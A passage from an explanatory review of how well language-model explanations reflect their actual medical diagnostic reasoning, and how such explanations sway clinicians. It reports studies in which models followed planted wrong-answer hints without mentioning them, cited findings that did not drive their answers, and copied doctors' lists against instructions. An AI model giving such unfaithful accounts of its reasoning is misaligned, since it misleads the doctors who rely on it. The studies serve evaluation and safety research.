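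*Right Diagnoses For the Wrong Reasons* (Verma, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, tested newer models on 50 cases in each set-up. Three rheumatology doctors accepted between 6 and 36 of the 50 justifications, depending on the model. DeepSeek R1 had the highest diagnostic accuracy, 82%, but 84% of the patients in the dataset had rheumatoid arthritis. If the 50 cases had a similar mix, diagnosing every patient with rheumatoid arthritis would have been slightly more accurate.

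Sometimes an explanation contradicts the answer in a way that a careful reader could notice. In *Large Language Models in Medical Term Classification and Unexpected Misalignment* (2023), GPT-4 often answered "yes" but gave reasons that implied "no". The researchers got more accurate results when they ignored its answers and used the conclusions its reasons supported.

Good reasons given with a correct answer are weak evidence that the model used those reasons to reach it. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) compared diagnosis and reasoning scores across 3,033 case-model combinations. It found a correlation of 0.85 and concluded that this rules out superficial pattern-matching. But reasoning scored well only if it closely matched an expert panel's. A model that recognized pneumonia by a superficial pattern could then recall the textbook reasons for pneumonia and score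 well on both, while a model that chose the wrong disease would usually give reasons that didn't match the panel's. The scores could therefore correlate strongly even if the stated reasons played no part in the diagnosis.

### Removing or reversing a finding

A more direct test is to take a finding that is decisive according to the explanation, delete it from the patient's note and run the model again. If the answer changes, the finding mattered. The same test can reveal findings that mattered but are missing from the explanation.

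Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, applied this to 30 questions from the US medical licensing exam, each describing a patient. GPT-4o listed the separate pieces of information in each question and rewrote the question without one of them. The researchers then collected 50 responses to each version, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If p(a) is the probability of answer a to the original question and q(a) is its probability after the removal, the effect of the finding is:

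effect = Σ q(a) × log [ q(a) / p(a) ]

The sum runs over all the answer options and is zero if the removal changes nothing. If the probabilities of two options shift from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%, the effect is about 0.31 with natural logarithms. Matton and colleagues also measured how often each finding appeared in the explanations as an influence. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between a finding's effect and how often it is cited, so it approaches 1 when the findings that affect the answer most are also cited most often.

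GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. With only 30 questions, the plausible ranges (0.18 to 0.77 for GPT-3.5, 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude) overlap too much to rank the models.

One question was about the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman with anorexia who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. She was alert but refused fluids and meals. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

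| Finding | Effect on the answer | Explanations that cited it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental state on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

The patient's mental state affected Claude's answer more than any other finding, but Claude's explanation didn't mention it. A doctor checking the advice would have looked again at her blood pressure and pulse, but would have had no reason to question whether she was really alert.

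An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may still use the deleted finding. The toy heart attack model uses troponin, but deleting it from the man's record doesn't change the answer because he also has ST elevation. Real notes also contain repeated information. If a researcher deletes "left calf swollen" but leaves in a request for an ultrasound of the left leg, the model may infer the swelling. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when findings are related in this way, and that GPT-4o sometimes made editing mistakes.

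*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) adapted a redaction test from *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024), which found that faithfulness varied with the model, the task and the type of explanation. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 100 licensing exam questions in up to five steps, each supported by an exact quotation from the question. Afolabi and colleagues then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer. Redundancy probably explains part of this result. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same disease, so a model could have used all five quotations and still have reached the same answer with any four.

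Afolabi and colleagues also report that deletions improved the models' answers more often than they harmed them, and treat this as likely evidence of unfaithfulness. Yet average accuracy fell for all three models, by one to five percentage points. The results differ because the researchers compared the share of wrong answers that deletions corrected with the share of right answers that deletions made wrong. Each model had originally got only 8 to 14 questions wrong and 86 to 92 right, so deletions could correct a higher share of answers than they made wrong and still correct fewer answers in total.

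Researchers can also test an explanation by changing details of the case. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed "reports fever" to "does not report fever", swapped "mild" and "severe", or altered the patient's age or sex. Across 11 models whose reasoning they could read, 72.9% of these edits neither appeared in the new reasoning nor changed the answer. For example, after they changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, Llama 3.1 8B still discussed the acute form.

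The 72.9% is weaker evidence than it looks. Two clinicians checked a sample of 197 edited questions and found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them, so leaving it unchanged was usually reasonable. A faithful explanation can also leave out a patient's age if it has no bearing on the answer. Under Matton and colleagues' measure, omitting a finding that had no effect on the answer counts in the explanation's favour. The mountain sickness case is a clearer failure, because the reasoning relied on a word that was no longer in the question.

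Both clinicians judged 10 of 75 changed answers to be harmful. In one, the model no longer classified a patient who appeared to have sepsis as urgent after an edit to the patient's demographic details.

### Planting a hint

Removing a finding tests the reasons that a model gives or might have given. Adding a cue with no medical content tests whether it will admit to a bad reason. The procedure has four steps:

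1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular option.
3. Keep the questions on which the model switched to that option.
4. Count how often its reasoning mentions the hint.

Anthropic used this design in its 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another study they describe, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which had no special training in reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) points out that the second study used only hints that appealed to a user's opinion. The rate therefore depends on the hint as well as the model.

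Afolabi and colleagues ran a medical version with the same 100 exam questions. They added a line that gave a wrong answer, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B".

| Model | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Fall in accuracy | Explanations that mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost none |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost none |

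Claude was more open about the hint but followed it about as often. Newer models have replaced all three, so these rates may not apply to the models a hospital would buy now. One earlier weakness seems to have faded. Example questions in which the correct answer was always in the same position had swayed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, lowering their accuracy by up to 36%. When Afolabi and colleagues tried a similar cue, their models wrongly chose the favoured position in at most 2% of cases.

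An instruction that names the correct answer is an unusually strong cue, and a model that gives that answer may just be following the instruction. Hospital notes contain subtler cues. If a referral letter says "probable embolism", a model might base its answer on that phrase but cite only the surgery and the swollen calf. The doctor would then count the referrer's opinion twice, once from the letter and again from a model that seemed to have reached the same diagnosis independently.

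In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that a chain of thought can omit a hint and still be faithful. Any short text leaves out most of what happens inside a model, so in their view an omission may show only that the text is incomplete. In some models, more than half of the explanations considered unfaithful for omitting a hint were faithful according to other tests. Models also mentioned hints more often when given more computing power, reaching 90% in some settings. Zaman and Srivastava also found that an unmentioned hint can change the reasoning a model writes, which then changes its answer.

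This is a fair objection to treating the hint test as a complete measure of faithfulness, but it is less reassuring to a doctor. If the referral letter decided the diagnosis, an explanation that leaves it out has a serious omission, even if every reason it gives influenced the answer. A high rate of mentions is also limited evidence of faithfulness, since an explanation can mention the hint and misreport everything else.

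### Editing the reasoning

Researchers can also change the written reasoning while keeping the question the same. They delete a step, insert an error or cut the text short, then let the model continue. Suppose a model has written that the woman's leg swelling appeared that morning, and a researcher changes this to "has been present since the operation". If the model now favours pneumonia, the sentence affected its answer. If it still concludes "embolism" without comment, it probably reached that answer some other way.

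Xu and colleagues made such edits for 14 models. The typical change in accuracy was about zero, and for 11 of the models it was no more than 1.6 percentage points. Nine of the models also did about as well, on the median, when they answered without writing any reasoning. Xu and colleagues call the reasoning "decorative", meaning that it doesn't cause the answer. They distinguish this from unfaithful reasoning, since decorative reasoning may still describe the real causes correctly or help a reader check the answer.

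Average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers, because some may have become wrong while others became right. The models could also still see the original question, so they could solve it afresh and ignore the damaged reasoning. Barez and colleagues add that edited reasoning may be unlike anything the model would write. If the answer changes, the unfamiliar text may be the cause.

Models sometimes make errors in their written reasoning and correct them unprompted. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that calculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 and then uses the correct value, 13, without comment. A diagnostic model would do something similar if it wrote that a patient's calf was normal and then counted calf swelling as evidence of an embolism. A reader can spot the contradiction but can't tell what produced the correction.

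The results may also depend on how hard the questions are. Barez and colleagues discuss evidence that models rely more on written reasoning when a problem is too hard to solve without it. Exam questions may be too easy to require written reasoning, especially if a model has seen them in training. In AbductionBench, writing out the reasoning first did help most models diagnose cases from published reports. Most of Xu and colleagues' models were also small, so their results provide little evidence of how the strongest systems diagnose difficult cases.

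Even when the answer changes to match edited reasoning, the explanation may be incomplete, because a hint or bias could have shaped the original reasoning. *CASE* tries to make models more faithful by training them to use their reasoning and by masking the shortcut from question to answer. This could give the written steps more influence on the answer, but it wouldn't by itself show why the model wrote them.

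### Judging an argument on its merits

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought shouldn't count as an explanation of a model until someone has tested it. They looked at 1,000 recent papers on the technique, 35 of them about medicine. In 14 of those 35, the method or the case for its safety depended on the chain of thought being a true account of the model's reasoning. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models, is more optimistic. It equates insight into a model's reasoning with explainable AI, and predicts that clinicians will be able to clarify their disagreements with models that give reasons.

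There is a good argument for using explanations that may be unfaithful. A doctor who reads a colleague's note doesn't need to know how the colleague reached the diagnosis. If the note says that the patient has just had surgery and that one leg swelled suddenly, the doctor can check these claims and decide whether they support an embolism, even if the colleague acted on a hunch. Barez and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model copies a diagnosis from similar patients in its training data and then defends it with textbook knowledge. The defence is unfaithful, but it can help a doctor verify the diagnosis.

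Three reasons have been given for holding models to a higher standard than people. First, people's claims in critical fields can be checked against other evidence, such as documents and licences. Second, training can teach a model to hide its aims, whereas people don't normally undergo training that separates their thoughts from their words. Third, researchers can inspect the inside of a model in ways that would be wrong or illegal with a person. The first reason is weaker in a hospital, where a doctor can check a model's claims against the patient's record just as easily as a colleague's. The third shows that faithfulness is a reasonable goal for researchers, but it doesn't help a doctor who has only the written explanation.

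The dispute is easier to settle for particular uses. When a doctor is deciding about one patient, can check every claim and knows enough to notice what is missing, the merits of the argument are what count. The suggestion of scurvy in Microsoft's test case was worth following up however the system reached it, because a blood test could confirm it.

Faithfulness matters for predicting what the model will do next. A hospital can't use a sound paragraph about this woman's calf to infer that the model will detect when the next patient's calf is normal, to rule out that the model treats men and women differently, or to find out why it made a mistake. A colleague's note has the same limits, but one colleague's habits don't usually affect thousands of patients.

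An explanation is also weaker evidence when the reader can't check it. In the hint test, models gave explanations for wrong answers as well as right ones. Suppose a model writes a convincing explanation for 95% of its correct diagnoses and 80% of its wrong ones. Reading a convincing explanation then multiplies the odds that the diagnosis is correct by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. A specialist can learn much more by checking the claims, which a patient often can't do.

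An unreliable explanation can still contain useful admissions. If a model writes that it chose embolism because the referral letter suggested it, the doctor has good reason to discount the answer. But the doctor learns very little about whether the letter mattered if the explanation doesn't mention it.

### What a formal explanation leaves out

A formal abductive explanation avoids this problem. Once a solver has proved that recent surgery and a fast pulse guarantee the toy program's output of "embolism", a hidden hint can't have changed that output. However, the proof doesn't describe the steps the program took.

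The explanation contains no medical reason, however. Most doctors who read "recent surgery, fast pulse" will think of clots that form when a patient lies still, and of a heart that beats faster when a clot blocks blood flow, but the program contains neither of these mechanisms. It would give the same formal explanation if its programmers had chosen the two features by accident.

A hospital could ask a language model to turn the two findings into a readable paragraph. The model might add that "surgery raises the risk of a clot". That would be correct, and a doctor could check it, but the solver's proof wouldn't cover it.

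## How explanations change clinicians' decisions, and how clinicians can check a differential diagnosis

A doctor who reads that surgery raises the risk of a clot may order a scan she would otherwise have skipped, or she may stop considering pneumonia. Researchers can measure these effects without knowing whether the explanation is faithful, by giving clinicians the same cases with different kinds of advice and comparing their diagnoses.

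### Step-by-step reasoning and lists of five

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis instead of choosing from options. One group had no help. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a differential diagnosis of five diseases with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

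The ranges below depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was also correct.

| | Diagnosis only | Differential diagnosis | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's first answer was correct | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no support | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Radiologists followed a correct first answer | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Radiologists followed a wrong first answer | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

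Only the step-by-step format gave a statistically significant gain over no support. It also beat the differential diagnosis format by 9.7 percentage points and the bare diagnosis by 7.2.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognize and correct GPT-4's errors. The last row of the table supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the differential diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation, so compared with a bare diagnosis, the reasoning may have helped mainly by persuading them to follow correct advice.

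GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, so the radiologists who saw that reasoning got better advice. The step-by-step format still had an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for this. But the advantage disappeared in the cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or equally wrong in all three formats. There, the radiologists scored 94% with the reasoning, 96% with the differential diagnosis, 90% with the bare diagnosis and 78% without support. The researchers point out that this comparison leaves out the cases in which the advice made the most difference.

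The poor result for the differential diagnosis is surprising, because doctors learn to think in such lists. GPT-4's first answer was wrong in seven of the 20 lists. The correct disease was second in three of those and missing from the other four. One patient, a 59-year-old woman with a painful eye that had been blind for years, had a mass in the eye socket and tumours in her liver. The step-by-step answer correctly named melanoma of the eye. The list included metastatic carcinoma, lymphoma and three other diseases, but not melanoma. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so readers stop looking for others. If so, a list that omits the correct disease can leave the doctor, like the model, choosing from what van Fraassen calls a "bad lot".

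GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups. The experiment used a version from early 2024, and a newer model would probably give wrong advice less often. The results are therefore better evidence about how radiologists respond to a format than about how much a current model would help them.

### When the advice is wrong

The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic transparent so that clinicians can review it. In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues (2023) ran a trial to test whether explanations could keep clinicians from being misled by a model with an obvious flaw.

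In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease. Some of the predictions they saw came from a reasonably accurate model, and others came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the areas of the X-ray that had most influenced the prediction.

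| Change from the clinicians' own accuracy of 73% | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | About −9 points |

The heat maps recovered 2.3 of the points lost to the biased model, a gain that Healthcare Dive reports was not statistically significant. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a patient without pneumonia whose heat map highlighted bone outside the lungs, because the model was estimating age from bone density. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia, although the heat map faithfully showed that the model relied on something no doctor would accept as a sign of it. To benefit from the heat map, a clinician had to notice the highlighted bone, realize it was irrelevant and discard the prediction.

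Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 points.

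That average covers all six cases. If the planted errors did no harm on the three cases with sound advice, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust. When a later suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

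Bergomi and colleagues compared three kinds of explanation in Pavia, using five correct and five incorrect predictions for each clinician. The clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions on average, so even if they accepted every correct one, they also accepted 72% of the incorrect ones. A prediction counted as incorrect if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, so some of the incorrect predictions may have been defensible.

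Automation bias may be partly an ordinary willingness to take advice. In *Do as AI say* (2021), physicians often failed to reject inaccurate advice, whether they were told it came from an AI system or a person.

Clinicians can also trust a model too little. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), dermatologists who had made a wrong diagnosis switched to the AI's correct one in only 139 of 1,384 cases. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 487 of 569 cases and abandoned it in the other 82. The advice therefore produced a small net gain of 57 correct diagnoses, although it could have corrected all 1,384 wrong ones.

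Trials with planted errors exaggerate the harm to expect from a good model, because the model in such a trial can be wrong half the time and a good model would be wrong much less often. But rare errors may be harder to catch, because a doctor who has seen 50 correct suggestions in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely.

### The white-box paradox

A model whose workings nobody can follow is often called a black box. *Painting the black box white* (2022) introduced the term "white-box paradox" for the risk that explanations make such a model look transparent when it isn't, and cause new errors. *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) applies the term when an explanation has no effect on accuracy or reduces it.

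In one study, 12 radiologists read 240 knee MRI scans with a simulated AI system that was right 80% of the time. For half of the scans, they gave their own diagnosis before they saw the system's. Some of the system's diagnoses came with a heat map.

| Support | Less experienced | More experienced |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 81% |
| Own diagnosis, then the AI's | 84% | 85% |
| Own diagnosis, then the AI's with a heat map | 73% | 80% |
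| AI's diagnosis from the start | 81% | 85% |
| AI's diagnosis with a heat map from the start | 83% | 86% |

When the radiologists answered first, the heat map removed the whole benefit of the advice, and the less experienced radiologists scored lower than they had without help. With so few participants, none of the differences between individual formats was statistically significant. However, a separate analysis found significantly more automation bias with heat maps in the answer-first format. The heat maps made the radiologists more likely to trust the system whether it was right or wrong.

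A little arithmetic shows how the same explanation can help in one trial and do harm in another. Let a be the share of cases in which the advice is correct. Let g be the accuracy that doctors gain on those cases when someone adds an explanation, and h the accuracy they lose on the rest. Then:

change in accuracy = a × g − (1 − a) × h

Suppose an explanation makes doctors more willing to follow any advice, so that their accuracy rises by five percentage points when the advice is correct and falls by ten when it is wrong. With a model that is right 80% of the time, the explanation raises overall accuracy by two points. With a model that is right half the time, it lowers accuracy by 2.5 points, even though it is equally persuasive. An explanation that also helped doctors reject wrong advice would turn the ten-point loss into a gain, and would improve accuracy with any model.

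Many explanations have little effect on clinicians' decisions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reviews a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI prediction. It was 88.5% when they also saw a heat map explaining the prediction, which was not a significant further gain. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), doctors were not significantly more likely to follow a recommendation when it came with an explanation. Several of them thought the listed reasons were physiologically implausible.

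Results probably also differ because some explanations are easier to check than others. A radiologist can compare "numerous masses in the liver" with the scan, but a coloured patch on a lung doesn't identify what the model found there. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) cites evidence that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, links over-reliance to time pressure and to explanations that users found highly reassuring.

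However, written reasoning doesn't always help. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), physicians diagnosed patients alone, then with a model's answer, then with its reasoning. Misleading answers kept their diagnoses from improving or made them worse, and the reasoning did not reduce this effect. These physicians saw the answer before the reasoning, while the radiologists in the GPT-4 experiment saw both together. The more important difference may be that few physicians know rare blood diseases well enough to find the flaw in a confidently worded argument about one.

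### Testing the model instead of explaining it

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to make decisions about individual patients safer. A heat map may highlight part of a lung that contains both a patch of infection and the edge of the heart. The doctor has to guess which one the model used, and she will tend to assume it was the one she would have used herself. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend testing models rigorously, both where developers built them and elsewhere, and warn against making explanations a condition for using a model.

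Supporters of this view often compare AI with drugs. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that patients who take them do better.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (2026) replies that human experts' explanations can be unfaithful too. It also cites an experiment in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they saw heat maps with the AI's output than when they saw the output alone, because they were better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. It accepts that explanations can't reliably reveal when a model depends on a spurious correlation.

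Another reply is that a validation study gives an average. If a model was right for 90% of the patients in a study, a doctor still can't tell whether it is right about the woman with the swollen calf. The study may also have included few patients who, like her, had surgery in the previous two weeks. The comparison with drugs is weaker here too, because a doctor can often see within days that a blood pressure drug isn't working, but a missed embolism may kill without warning.

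A hospital can test an explanation as it tests a model, by comparing clinicians' decisions with and without it, and the trials suggest that this could resolve much of the dispute. Heat maps did poorly on this test in the trial of biased models but well in the lung lesion experiment. Ghassemi and her co-authors are right that an explanation can't replace such a test. But a doctor who has to decide about one patient today can still check the model's claims.

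### Checking one differential diagnosis

Suppose a language model is given the record of the woman with the swollen calf and lists pulmonary embolism, pneumonia and heart failure, in that order. It writes that she had surgery nine days ago, has a newly swollen left calf and became breathless over a few minutes. It adds that a D-dimer, a blood test for fragments of dissolved clot, could rule out an embolism, and cites a guideline.

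Her doctor could make six checks. The times are rough estimates for a short record, not measurements.

| Check | Errors it catches | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm each cited finding in the record | Findings that the model invented, altered or misdated | 1–2 minutes |
| List the findings that the top diagnosis leaves unexplained | Omitted evidence, or a second disease | 2–3 minutes |
| Look for dangerous diagnoses that are missing | A list without the true disease | 1 minute |
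| Open the cited sources | Sources that don't exist or don't support the claim | 2–5 minutes each |
| Name the test that would best separate the top hypotheses | Plans for tests that can't settle the question | 1 minute, plus the test |
| Follow up the outcome | Errors that passed every other check | A few minutes, weeks later |

The record confirms the left knee operation and the sudden breathlessness. But a nurse had already noted a swollen left calf on the day of the operation. The swelling isn't new, and the surgery may explain it, so it supports an embolism much less than the model's account implies.

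Small changes like this are easy to miss. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), a model's output described a patient as having a fever when the recorded temperature was 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), below the usual threshold. A participant pointed this out, and the model's reply accepted the correction. GPT-4's reasoning about the woman with melanoma listed "pathological confirmation" as evidence, although the case description included only that surgeons had removed the eye to obtain tissue, not what the tissue showed.

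Confirming the cited findings can't show what the model left out, so the doctor next reads the record. She finds a temperature of 38.9 °C and a shadow on the chest X-ray, which make pneumonia at least as likely as embolism. With a long record this check can take far more than three minutes, so she might limit it to the past two weeks.

To find diagnoses the model missed, she needs a list from another source. Emergency doctors learn one for sudden chest pain and breathlessness that includes heart attack, collapsed lung, a tear in the aorta and embolism. The model omitted the first three. An ECG takes a few minutes and may reveal a heart attack, and she can look again at the X-ray for a collapsed lung. Comparing the lists is quick, but each disease she adds may lead to another test, so she has to weigh how likely and how dangerous that disease is.

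The guideline exists, but it recommends the D-dimer for ruling out an embolism only when the Wells score makes one "unlikely". Treating embolism as the leading diagnosis is enough to move this woman's Wells score into the "likely" range. The model therefore contradicted itself by ranking embolism first and then proposing a test meant for patients in whom it is unlikely. A doctor who only confirmed that the guideline was real would have missed this. Opening every source takes too long, so the doctor can start with those that affect what she does next.

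The best test is one whose result is common under one hypothesis and rare under the other, because the result multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two probabilities. Suppose the clinician now puts the chance of embolism at 40%. Surgery and infection both raise the D-dimer, so it might be high in 95% of patients like this one who have an embolism and in 85% of those who don't. A CT scan of the lung arteries might show a clot in 90% of those with an embolism and wrongly suggest one in 5% of the others. These figures are invented, but the contrast between the tests is realistic.

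| Result | Chance of embolism afterwards |
|---|---|
| Raised D-dimer | 43% |
| Clot on the CT scan | 92% |
| No clot on the CT scan | 7% |

The D-dimer result that the clinician would almost certainly get would not help her decide. The scan could settle the question, and it might also confirm pneumonia because it shows the lung tissue. It takes perhaps an hour and involves some radiation and an injection of dye that can occasionally harm the kidneys. Changing a finding and running the model again, as researchers do to test faithfulness, would be faster and avoid these risks, but it would give her no information about the woman's lungs.

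Following up on the outcome is the check busy doctors most easily skip. If the scan shows no clot and the woman goes home with antibiotics, someone should find out whether she recovered or came back with an embolism. Follow-up shows the doctor which checks failed and provides data the hospital needs to judge the model, though it comes too late to help with the original decision.

The first five checks could easily take 10 minutes or more, not counting the tests. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors spent 10 to 12 minutes on a whole written case, including time with the AI, so the full sequence might double the time a case takes. A busy doctor could do the first three checks for every patient, which takes about five minutes, and keep the others for patients whose treatment depends on the answer. Software could save time by linking each cited finding to its place in the record.

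### Writing one's own list first

A doctor might also write down her own differential diagnosis before looking at the model's, hoping to judge the advice rather than start from it. There is little evidence that this makes her more accurate, and some evidence that it makes her less accurate.

Everett and colleagues built a version of GPT-4 that gives its own assessment, compares it with the physician's and comments on the differences. They randomly assigned 70 American physicians to see the AI's assessment before or after giving their own. They used a rubric to score the differential diagnosis, the evidence, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

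| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Own answer first, then the AI's | 82% |
| AI's answer first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was too small to detect a difference much below ten points. But doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps. Among doctors who answered before consulting the AI, consulting it improved these decisions in 36% of cases and made them worse in 8%.

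The second experiment by Cabitza and colleagues provides stronger evidence for showing clinicians the AI's answer first. Forty-four cardiology residents and specialists read 20 ECGs with a simulated system that was right 70% of the time. Those who saw its diagnosis from the start were right in about 82% of cases, compared with 63–69% for those who gave their own answer first.

The size of this effect is hard to believe. Residents diagnosed 45% of cases correctly without help, but 83% when they saw the system's diagnosis first. Even if they accepted every correct diagnosis from the system, they would have had to get 43% of the cases it got wrong right, almost their unaided score. That would mean they showed practically no automation bias, unlike the doctors in most other experiments. The two orders also involved different readers, so some of the gap may come from differences between the groups.

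The order in which the doctor and the AI answer affects the AI too. Everett and colleagues compared the doctors' three initial diagnoses with the AI's list in a sample of cases. All three were on the AI's list in 48% of cases when the AI had received the doctor's answer, but in only 3% when it had not. The AI copied from the doctors even though it was instructed to ignore their answers. A doctor who pastes in her own list and gets it back may think that a second opinion has confirmed it, so she should not share her list until the AI has answered.

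Doctors still have good reasons to write their own differential before seeing the model's. It takes a minute or two and shows whether they had thought of something the model left out. Hospitals also need that record to see how often the advice improves or worsens a diagnosis. Cabitza and colleagues recommend that hospitals have clinicians answer first when a system is introduced and at intervals afterwards, to detect automation bias and fading skills, even though answering first led to worse results in the researchers' experiments.

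### Checks across many patients

Clinicians can learn little about a model from one patient's outcome, because whether a single differential diagnosis is right depends partly on luck. A hospital can use records from several hundred patients to measure top-k accuracy, which is the share of patients whose true diagnosis is among the model's first k suggestions.

GPT-4's lists for the radiologists had a top-1 accuracy of 65% and top-2 and top-5 accuracies of 80%, so the last three suggestions never added a correct diagnosis. Medical Economics reports that OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset. Top-k accuracy never falls as k increases, so a vendor can improve the figure by making the list longer. A hospital should choose k according to how many diseases its doctors will consider.

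The measure also counts a missed embolism and a missed pulled muscle equally, so a hospital should calculate it separately for dangerous diseases. Small samples make it unreliable. With 20 cases, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 18 points, compared with about five points for 300 cases. And a correct diagnosis on the list doesn't help if the doctor ignores it. The radiologists who received lists with a top-5 accuracy of 80% did barely better than those without support.

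Calibration measures how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. If a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of embolism, about 30 of them should have one. Suppose a hospital follows up 200 breathless patients and finds the following:

| Model's stated chance of embolism | Patients | Patients with an embolism |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 8 (8%) |
| 30% | 60 | 12 (20%) |
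| 80% | 40 | 22 (55%) |

The model is about right at the low end and much too confident at the high end. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps and weights each by its share of the patients:

(100/200 × 2) + (60/200 × 10) + (40/200 × 25) = 9 percentage points

In this group, 42 of 200 patients (21%) had an embolism. A program that gave every patient a 21% chance would be perfectly calibrated, but it couldn't help a doctor decide whom to scan. Calibration can also differ between groups of patients, so a program that is well calibrated at a specialist centre may not be in a general emergency department.

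Many language models rank diseases without giving probabilities. Spitzer and colleagues note that GPT-4 did not calculate any when it ordered its lists. The hospital can prompt the model for a percentage, or it can measure how often the top-ranked disease is correct and give its doctors that figure. Either way, it has to follow up patients who were not scanned. Doctors mostly scan patients they already suspect of having an embolism, so scan data alone would leave out most of the embolisms that both the doctor and the model missed.

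Software can do some of the checking of sources and records. SourceCheckup, which Kevin Wu and colleagues described in 2025, splits a model's answer into statements, opens the web pages the answer cites and uses a language model to judge whether they support each statement. Its verdicts agreed with the consensus of a panel of doctors 88% of the time. When the researchers applied it to GPT-4o with web search, the cited sources did not support about 30% of the statements, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

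VeriFact, which Philip Chung and colleagues described in 2025, checks statements about a patient against the patient's record. It searches the record for relevant passages and uses a language model to assess whether they support each statement. In a test on summaries of hospital stays for 100 patients, its verdicts matched the clinicians' combined verdict up to 92.7% of the time, while the highest agreement between individual clinicians was 88.5%.

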